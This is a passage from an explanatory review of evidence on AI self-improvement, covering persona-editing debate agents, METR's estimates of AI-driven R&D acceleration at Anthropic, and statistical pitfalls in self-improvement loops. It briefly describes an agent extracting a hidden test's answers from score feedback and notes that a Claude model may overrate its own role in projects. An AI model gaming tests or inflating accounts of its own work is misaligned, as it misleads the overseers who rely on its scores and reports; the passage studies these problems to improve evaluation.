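Holding 1,000 contests makes the comparison of these particular agents more precise, but it doesn't show how much the agents would differ if Bailey ran the discussions again. Bailey's uncertainty estimates for AlphaRank have the same limitation because they come from resampling the contests.

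Shalev and colleagues ran each of their settings ten times, which shows how much scores can vary between runs of the same setting. On the cooling tasks, agents whose instructions came from a trained model averaged 49.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points across runs. With the untrained model, they averaged 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the untrained model would score higher about a third of the time when one run of each is compared. Those tasks and models differ from Bailey's, so the figures don't measure the variation in Dialectica, but they show why one run per condition is weak evidence.

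### What the judges were comparing

The prompts asked for answers of 200 to 400 words, and Bailey reports no other control for length. One answer could therefore be twice as long as its rival and still follow the instructions. Agents with long lists of priorities may also have mentioned more considerations, which would help them if the judge favours longer or broader answers.

The judge's instructions may have added to this effect. GPT-4.1 was told to look for an expert who had gained a nuanced understanding through "extensive engagement with these issues", and the agents with memory were told to display that kind of experience. This could help them against the baseline, though not against one another. Edited personas might still have an advantage, because they contained phrases about equity, trade-offs and implementation that matched the judge's criteria.

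The human comparison is hard to interpret because Bailey doesn't say who the judges were, how many there were, what they knew about climate policy or how often they agreed with one another. More importantly, Bailey doesn't report which conditions they preferred. Suppose GPT-4.1 chose the full Qwen agent over the baseline 73% of the time, and people agreed with 80% of its choices. If people disagreed at the same rate whichever agent it chose, they would prefer the full agent about 64% of the time. If they disagreed only when it chose the full agent, they would prefer that agent only 53% of the time.

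The test questions were broader than the discussion topics, covering climate policy, environmental justice, economics, strategy and how to combine different goals. Some were close to the carbon-market discussions, such as how to protect Indigenous rights while pursuing global environmental goals. Others were further away, such as which communication strategies change environmental behaviour. The agents therefore did more than repeat answers they had practised. But Bailey doesn't separate the results by type of question, so it is unclear whether the agents also improved on the more distant ones. Bailey expects the advantage to be highly specific to the topic and leaves transfer between topics for further research.

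### What changed in the agents' arguments

Bailey also read some of the discussion logs for signs of learning. The clearest example is the technology positivist, which argued in the first discussion that automated systems could eliminate the need for hierarchical consultation. By the ninth, the version with editing called for communities to help define and adjust the measures of fairness, while the version with memory alone still favored technical performance measures over "subjective consultations". Both versions were answering the same question, so the change of topic can't explain the difference between them. But the example compares only one pair of agents, and Bailey doesn't mention a second reader or any attempt to hide which version was which.

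Other parts of the logs are less convincing. After the first round of the seventh discussion, the environmental scientist wrote that it should prepare case studies about sovereignty and technology. It made similar resolutions after later rounds, including one to cite Indigenous-led projects. Yet none of its later statements in that discussion names such a project or discusses technology. They mostly repeat general phrases about "hybrid governance" and "adaptive" frameworks. The game-playing agents described earlier also wrote down sensible lessons and then failed to apply them.

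The agents also became more alike. The Indigenous rights advocate and the technology positivist began with very different views but ended up recommending many of the same things, such as feedback loops, repeated validation and adaptable measures. Bailey interprets this as growing sophistication, but it may instead show that a model's position drifts towards the text in its prompt. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after being given 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, without any adversarial prompts. Either explanation could account for a log in which one agent adopts another's idea.

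### How much of the claim survives

Bailey's best reply is that several kinds of evidence agree. Agents with editing had the two highest Elo ratings for both models, and the other two ranking methods also favoured them. A second judge model reached similar conclusions, and the logs contain changes that could explain the higher scores. The agents also never saw the judge's verdicts during the discussions, so they had no chance to learn its weaknesses, as systems trained on a judge's scores can.

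The agreement between ranking methods adds little evidence, because all three use the same verdicts. If GPT-4.1 favoured a certain style of answer, that bias would affect all three rankings. Keeping the judge out of the discussions also doesn't remove a bias that language models share. An agent that edits its persona to sound more sophisticated may move towards what another language model rates as sophisticated.

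The agreement between the two models is stronger evidence. With and without web access, each model had a higher rating when it could edit its persona, by 158 and 206 points for Qwen and by 64 and 74 for o4-mini. These four comparisons come from eight separate series of discussions. If editing had no effect and each comparison was equally likely to go either way, all four would favour editing only one time in 16. Chance alone is therefore a fairly unlikely explanation, although the size of the effect remains uncertain.

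Letting these agents edit their personas after discussion probably led them to write answers that GPT-4.1 preferred on related questions, with a larger effect for Qwen than for o4-mini. The experiment doesn't show that discussion caused the improvement, that people with relevant knowledge would prefer the answers, or that the agents would give better advice.

No replication of Dialectica appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest later work is probably CoNL, which Sui and Hooi (2026) present in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*. CoNL also uses conversation to improve models on tasks such as ethical reasoning, but it tries to improve the evaluator as well. Sui and Hooi argue that a judge that can't recognise a good solution can't provide a useful training signal. Dialectica uses its judge only for the final test, but a poor judge would make those results hard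 to trust too.

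## AI research in laboratories: claims that outsiders can only partly check

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. This self-improvement loop is far larger in scale than that of the self-rewriting coding agents. Engineers can test many of its steps, for example by checking whether a new training method beats the old one at the same cost. The models' overall contribution is much harder to isolate. Researchers could rerun the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive to see what the archive contributed, but nobody can rerun a year of a company's research without its models. During that year the company also speeds up research by buying computing power (compute), hiring staff and collecting data.

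Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It includes the share of work that Claude does, staff reports of how much faster they work, and how fast benchmark scores rise. Outsiders can also count published discoveries. One of these measures can rise without the others. For instance, if a shortage of good ideas limits research, Claude could write nearly all the code without making research any faster.

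### Code written and projects led by Claude

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae (2026) describes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The figure measures Claude's share of the code, not how much useful work gets done. For example, if engineers used to write 100 lines a day and now write ten while Claude writes 90, Claude's share is 90% but total output hasn't changed.

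Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing puts the figure at over 45 times for the third quarter. Research almost certainly didn't speed up more than fivefold between the two quarters, so the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic warns that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

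Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies more than twice as much research per person. Thomas Kwa works at Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, and notes that others there disagree. A simple economic model shows how such an argument works. Let C be the amount of coding, N the amount of other work and a the share of time that coding took before AI. Then

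research output = C^a × N^(1 − a).

If coding used to take up half of working time, and the amount of code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If coding took up only a quarter of the time, the factor is about 1.7. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI. A commenter on Kwa's post objected that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas but doesn't find good ones any more often.

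In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If they applied the same standard throughout, general leniency would not easily explain so large a rise. The 26% figure is less certain, because it depends on what a model counts as leading a project, and a Claude model may overrate Claude's role. Researchers could check it by rating a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show whether projects led by Claude finish sooner.

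### What staff report

People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

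METR tried to update the experiment but concluded in February that the new data were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than a year earlier.

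By November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic were reporting a median speed-up of two times and a mean of over three, according to a summary by Hjalmar Wijk quoted in *Wunan's Shortform*. Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found serious faults in the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw a 1% chance. METR recommended adding an option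 for chances below 1%.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic sent follow-up questions only to those five. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

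METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science. Its more lasting objection was that a model can greatly accelerate AI research without being able to do all of it. For example, people might choose the overall direction while the model runs and analyses every experiment.

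### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's next investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured acceleration directly. It drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

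The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but this figure depended on which models METR included and how it analysed them.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
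| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

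In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders cannot test those models themselves.

There are good reasons to believe that progress has sped up. Every analysis in the table gives a figure above one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, found acceleration on three of four measures of progress across the industry. The change was also larger than investigators expected, which makes it less likely to be a product of wishful analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial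 one either.

Anthropic's private figures supported the same conclusion. Its public report in August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because METR's own estimate also relies on Anthropic's data.

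The distinction matters because Anthropic treats a large acceleration as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

All these estimates mainly concern well-specified tasks. Epoch AI found its acceleration in programming and maths, where programs can check the answers and companies have deliberately trained their models to improve. Progress on tasks without such checks may have been slower. Benchmarks can also overstate how useful a model's work is. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would have refused about half of the patches by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If that share stayed constant over time,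 benchmarks would overstate how useful the agents were but not how fast their usefulness grew in proportional terms. If the share rose, benchmarks would overstate that growth too.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI added the equivalent of 80% of the old pace, and without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one. The estimate of the acceleration is also uncertain. If the pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI's contribution would be 24% of the old pace, and if it is three times, 160%.

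Benchmark scores alone cannot establish the 80% figure for AI's share, because they would rise in the same way whatever caused the improvement. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. But ruling out training compute does not establish that AI's share is 80%. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

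Stronger evidence may exist, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so seeing the material might not settle the question.

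Readers therefore had to rely much more on METR's judgement in November than in May, when METR published its objections to the survey in detail and anyone could judge them. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's terms with Anthropic had also improved since May, when the company could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic didn't use that veto or redact anything.

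Research compute, which runs the experiments that test new ideas, offers another explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where L is research labour, including work by AI, and K is research compute. If both double, progress doubles. If compute stays the same, labour has to rise about 3.5 times to produce the same result. When the two rise together, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI's contribution to labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

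Tadepalli's argument shows that AI's share could be much smaller. It doesn't prove that the share is smaller, because Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from the company's incentives instead of measuring it. The share also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, some of the gain from that compute would not have happened without AI. That gain counts as due to AI when estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI, but not when estimating what better models alone would achieve with compute held fixed.

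### Counting discoveries in public

Outsiders can avoid the problem of redactions by looking at public results. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, METR (2026) plotted public discoveries over time and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. It counted any advance in public knowledge, whether or not AI had contributed. Agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

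Human Progress's *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* reports that by August METR had found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, a smaller one in maths and no dramatic change in optimisations. The maths finding is already out of date because AI systems proved several famous conjectures that autumn.

Counting all discoveries avoids having to decide who deserves credit for each one, but the counts then can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. More people searching for security flaws would raise the count even if their tools were no better. The result for optimisations is perhaps the most relevant to AI research, which depends on more efficient algorithms. But AI companies have good reasons to keep such improvements secret, and METR notes that they may be making discoveries they don't disclose, so a flat public count is weak evidence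 that research inside these companies isn't accelerating.

Evidence from academic papers was similarly mixed. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed a large online archive in June. Output per author had increased since November 2022, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. Papers did not appear to contain more results, as measured by figures, tables and theorems. The number of papers grew fastest in AI, where many more now mention language models.

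### Why the measurements are getting harder

Improvements in the models are also making tests harder to design. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Because the tasks changed, the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

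Kinniment and colleagues also find that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. They report progress even on tasks that are hard to score automatically. But a test that a model nearly always passes can't show whether its successor is better, and comparing models on tasks that take people weeks is slow and expensive.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that one such comparison, in which two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model that now completes 27-hour tasks half the time will be followed before the spring of 2027 by one that completes 54-hour tasks half the time. That later model would probably complete somewhat more than half of the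 50 tasks, so they would still be useful for measuring progress, but they would become less useful with each further doubling.

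## Telling a real gain from chance, extra effort and better search

A self-improvement loop often keeps a version of the agent that scored well partly by luck, so the score overstates that version's ability even when the benchmark is sound and the agent hasn't tampered with it.

### The best of eighty identical agents

Suppose a loop produces 80 equally good agents, and each has an independent 50% chance of passing each of 60 tasks. An agent passes 30 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.87 tasks. In percentage terms, the mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 6.45 points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best agent should score about

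50% + 2.43 × 6.45% ≈ 65.7%.

An exact calculation gives 65.5%. A single agent has a 1.4% chance of passing at least 39 tasks (65%), but the chance that at least one of the 80 agents does so is 67%.

On new held-out tasks, the winner still has a 50% chance of solving each one, so its expected score is 50% and the apparent 15-point gain disappears on average. Its actual score would vary, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points on 60 tasks or 2.0 points on 600.

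A loop that tested these agents in turn and kept each new best would also log repeated improvements. Ignoring ties, the i-th agent has a 1/i chance of being the best so far, so the loop would accept about four improvements on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/80), none of them real. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) derive this result for any number of versions in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. The false gain is smaller when the agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks, and it vanishes when their results are identical.

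The effect of lucky scoring is too small to explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise on SWE-bench. It also can't explain the gain Ren and colleagues reported for ELITE, because ELITE's loop received no task scores.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions or solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a selection set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

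Selection can even make a harmful change look useful. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the error in its measured effect has a standard deviation of 5 points. The loop accepts the rewrite only if it measures a gain, which requires an error above +5 points and happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 7.6 points, so the measured gain averages 2.6 points even though the rewrite lowers accuracy by 5. Harmful proposals were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the one they would replace, depending on the model and task.

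GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, had the same problem when Hu and Tang ran it with 16 selection tasks. On question classification, the scores it uses to choose between prompts rose by 38.8 points, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On sorting bank customers' queries, those scores rose by 18.8 points, but the held-out gain was 1.2. GEPA's designers used separate test sets to measure the gains they published.

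A separate audit helped over whole runs, but stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably do so. Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection, using a tenth of the resources of the loop's own tests. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is as large as many reported improvements, so confirming a gain of a few points takes several hundred tasks.

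### Why a hidden test wears out

Lu's example of the hundred hidden tasks showed that hiding a test does not protect it if a loop uses it repeatedly. An agent can also work out the answers from its scores. Suppose a hidden test has 60 true-or-false questions, and the agent learns only its total score. It submits arbitrary answers, then changes its answer to the first question. It keeps the change if the total rises and reverses it if the total falls. After doing this for every question, it has a perfect score without having seen any of them, but it would get only about half the answers right on a new test. The agent could do the same if it learned only whether each change was an improvement.

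Statisticians call this problem adaptive reuse. Each new submission depends on the results of earlier ones, so the test no longer provides independent evidence. Two 2015 papers, *The Reusable Holdout* by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues and *The Ladder* by Blum and Hardt, propose ways to limit the damage when many submissions share one test. Chen and colleagues note that later studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of Kaggle competitions found less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts. An agent that edits its general instructions can't change one answer at a time, so information about the test probably leaks more slowly than in the true-or-false example.

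Fresh paired evaluation avoids the leak by drawing new tasks for every comparison, after the loop has finalized both versions. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so neither gets an easier set. Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If the two versions are about equally good and exactly one of them passes on 10% of tasks, the standard error of the measured gain on 600 shared tasks is about 1.3 points. If they attempted separate sets of 600 tasks and each passed half, the standard error would be about 2.9 points.

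Lu gives a rule for accepting a new version from such a test. Let Ȳ be its average lead over m fresh tasks, where each task's difference in score lies between −1 and 1. The loop accepts the new version only if

Ȳ > τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ)/m),

where τ is the smallest gain worth having, δ is the permitted chance of a false acceptance, and b allows for the difference between test and use that Improvement Fidelity measures. With 600 tasks, a 5% chance of error and both τ and b set to zero, the new version needs a lead of 10 points. If the loop makes twenty such comparisons and wants at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance, each comparison gets δ = 0.25% and the required lead rises to 14 points. The rule is demanding because it covers every possible spread of scores. If the results differ on only 10% of tasks, an ordinary one-sided test would require a lead of only about 2 points for a single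 comparison.

### Controls and the explanations they remove

Even on fresh tasks, an agent can do better for reasons other than learning. The table lists five controls and what each one rules out.

| Control | What the researchers do | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No-update agent | Put the unchanged agent through the same tests | The scores are noisy, or later tasks are easier |
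| Equal compute | Let the unchanged agent spend the same budget on extra attempts | More attempts would have done as well |
| Random or irrelevant updates | Give the agent shuffled or unrelated lessons | Any change, or any extra text, would have helped |
| Repeated full runs | Restart the whole loop several times | One run was lucky |
| Shuffled task order | Give the same tasks in several orders | The original order made learning unusually easy |

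Most studies leave out several of these controls. Chen and colleagues examined 90 papers that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement is meant to help produce the next. Only 37% compared results at an equal budget, 22% tested the results of two or more full runs on separate tasks, and 19% used a control with the feedback removed or randomised. An AI assistant did most of the classification. In a random sample that people checked, the share with repeated runs was lower, at 14%.

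### Gains that shrank and gains that held

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a no-update control to study which problems a model learns and forgets during training. An unchanged Qwen3-8B answered each of 200 maths problems once in each of two tests, and appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. The main cause was that the server processed many requests together, which can alter a model's output even when its settings rule out random choices. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to four. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 answers also removed nearly all the false changes.

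The same control confirmed that some losses were real. On a larger set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, training made the model lose between 88 and 106 problems that it had been solving, while the unchanged model appeared to lose about eight.

When every method had equal compute, rewriting the harness lost its apparent advantage on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each method five attempts per task and let it use the benchmark's tests. An agent with an unchanged harness solved 82.0% of tasks at least once in five independent attempts, while an agent that rewrote its harness between attempts solved 79.0%. An agent that kept its harness but learned from its previous attempt at the task solved 87.1%.

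Wang and colleagues also developed harnesses on 45 of the tasks, used ten more to choose among them, and tested the chosen harnesses on the other 34. The success rate, averaged over three models, was 63.2% both before and after this process. Each test used only two runs, so the experiment could have missed a gain of one or two percentage points.

Harness changes helped in unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it. With the same budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, including one that compared successive images of the game. Extra attempts don't explain these gains, but each harness was adapted to a single game, so the result doesn't show that the agents became better at new games.

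Repeatedly prompting a model can also sometimes match *AlphaEvolve*-style systems, which improve a solution by rewriting code. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two basic methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per attempt. Asking the model for independent solutions matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model earlier solutions before asking for the next one matched or beat it on six.

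For agents that learn from experience, unrelated and scrambled memories are a useful control. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) tested Minecraft agents with no earlier experience and with relevant, unrelated or scrambled experience. With relevant experience, one of three scores was 0.04 higher on a task involving different kinds of wood, but all three were lower on two toolmaking tasks. There were only five runs per condition and every confidence interval included zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether relevant experience helps or hurts.

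ReasoningBank's designers reported that their memory system produced gains of 4.6 to 8.3 points on simulated websites, but repeated runs and shuffled tasks both weakened the case for it. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the system three times with GPT-5-mini and told it correctly which attempts had succeeded. The average gain was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The gain may be smaller partly because the starting agent was stronger and already solved 54.8% of the tasks without memory.

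Memory also made the results vary more between runs. On tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues explain that a chance event early in a run affects what the agent stores, which then affects later tasks.

The usual task order had also helped agents with memory. The agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of many later ones, so an agent with memory could learn from easy tasks before reaching hard ones. When the tasks were shuffled, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5 points. Giving the agent clearer information about the website and the grading criteria recovered only 31% of the lost performance.

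### Does the improved agent make better improvements?

Testing for recursive self-improvement requires one more control, because a better agent isn't necessarily better at producing further gains. In an example from Chen and colleagues, agents A and B both score zero, and any improvement method adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If researchers test the old method on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as effective, although the two are equally good. To compare the methods fairly, researchers have to run both from the same starting agent with the same budget.

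Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement made this comparison. In one of them, MetaRSI, the updated method added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) ran three searches led by an improved agent and three led by the original, all from the same starting point. The final scores averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the original, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

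*SelfSearch* (2026) reports a small benefit from letting the editor change too. When the original agent made every edit, the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 points lower with a GPT model and 2.9 points lower with a DeepSeek model. This comparison does not quite test whether the changed editor is better at editing, because the two editors are soon working on different code.

### Finding answers faster without solving more tasks

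A gain that remains after all these controls may mean that the agent solves the same tasks more often or with less effort, or that it solves tasks it previously could not, which expands its coverage.

Lu's October 2026 experiment separates the two exactly, using small logic programs and no language model. Each program takes eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in pairs until one output remains. Each of the seven steps uses AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). This gives 3⁷ = 2,187 programs, each of which behaves differently. The repair agent starts with a program that uses AND at every step and has to find the one that matches a hidden table of correct outputs.

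One version of the agent tries the 2,187 programs in a fixed order and checks each one with a verifier until it finds a correct one. It needs an average of (2,187 + 1)/2 = 1,094 verifier calls. The other version uses the same order, but when a program fails, the verifier also returns an input that the program got wrong, along with the correct output. The agent then skips every later program that would fail on that input, which reduces the average to 10.42 calls.

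Both versions eventually find all 2,187 targets, but the one with feedback needs only about a hundredth as many verifier calls. Total computing falls by less, because the agent still has to check the skipped programs against its stored examples.

Changing the agent's permissions did change its coverage. When Lu let it edit only the four steps that read the inputs directly, it could reach just 3⁴ = 81 targets. A smaller program with four inputs shows why it couldn't reach the others. Suppose the target is "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)", and the agent can edit the steps inside the brackets but not the final step, which is fixed as AND. When a and b are true and c and d are false, the correct output is true. But AND, OR and XOR all give false when both inputs are false, so whichever one the agent picks for the second bracket, the final AND gives false. More searching can't fix this, but letting the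 agent edit the final step makes the target reachable.

The boundary is much less clear for a language model. Random sampling can produce almost any text, so a problem the model has never solved may be one it solves very rarely. Researchers therefore have to measure coverage for a stated number of attempts.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on a problem is p, the chance of at least one success is

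1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers collect n answers, of which c are correct, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one.

As with majority voting, training can raise a model's pass@1 while shrinking its coverage. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of eight problems out of ten and no chance on the other two. After training, it has a 90% chance on each of six problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 8% to 54%. But with 14 or more attempts per problem, the base model has the higher expected score, and with 64 it solves almost 80% of the problems on average, while the trained model solves 60%.

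Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up when given many. This suggests that training mainly made the models more likely to give solutions they could already find.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support. It examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts. But it also solved an average of 23.5% of them on a single attempt, so they were probably too easy to reveal a new ability.

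Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in 2025 for prolonged reinforcement learning, according to Xu and colleagues. One possible reason is that training can reward a solution only after the model has produced it. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has less than a 0.2% chance of containing a success. Long practice on related problems might raise that chance enough for the model to start learning from the hard problem too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* takes a middle position, that short training mostly brings out existing abilities and longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

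Zhang and colleagues examined a model's answers to find the source of its gain from reinforcement learning. Training raised the four-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, a demanding American maths competition. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice of next token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

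With 256 attempts, the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%. The trained model's answers had become less varied, with an average of 3.2 different openings across 16 answers to a problem, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The experiment supports the view that training sharpens a few important decisions, with some loss of variety. It doesn't rule out new abilities, because the borrowed tokens may carry knowledge that the base model lacks.

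New abilities are also harder to measure than pass@k suggests. A common rule counts a problem as newly solved if the model failed every attempt before training and succeeded at least once afterwards. Xu and colleagues applied this rule to an unchanged model, using 128 attempts for each round. Of the 25 AIME problems the model had not solved in the first round, the rule counted seven as newly solved in the second. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of failing all of the first 128 attempts, and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

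To get a more reliable baseline, the researchers combined 1,408 attempts by the untrained model, which had solved 22 problems at most five times each. Training on a stronger model's answers (distillation) improved results on 8 to 11 of these problems, while three forms of self-training improved results on zero to two. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems the untrained model had never solved.

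Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied answers has more opportunities to be right by accident. Proofs or fully checked programs would be better evidence.

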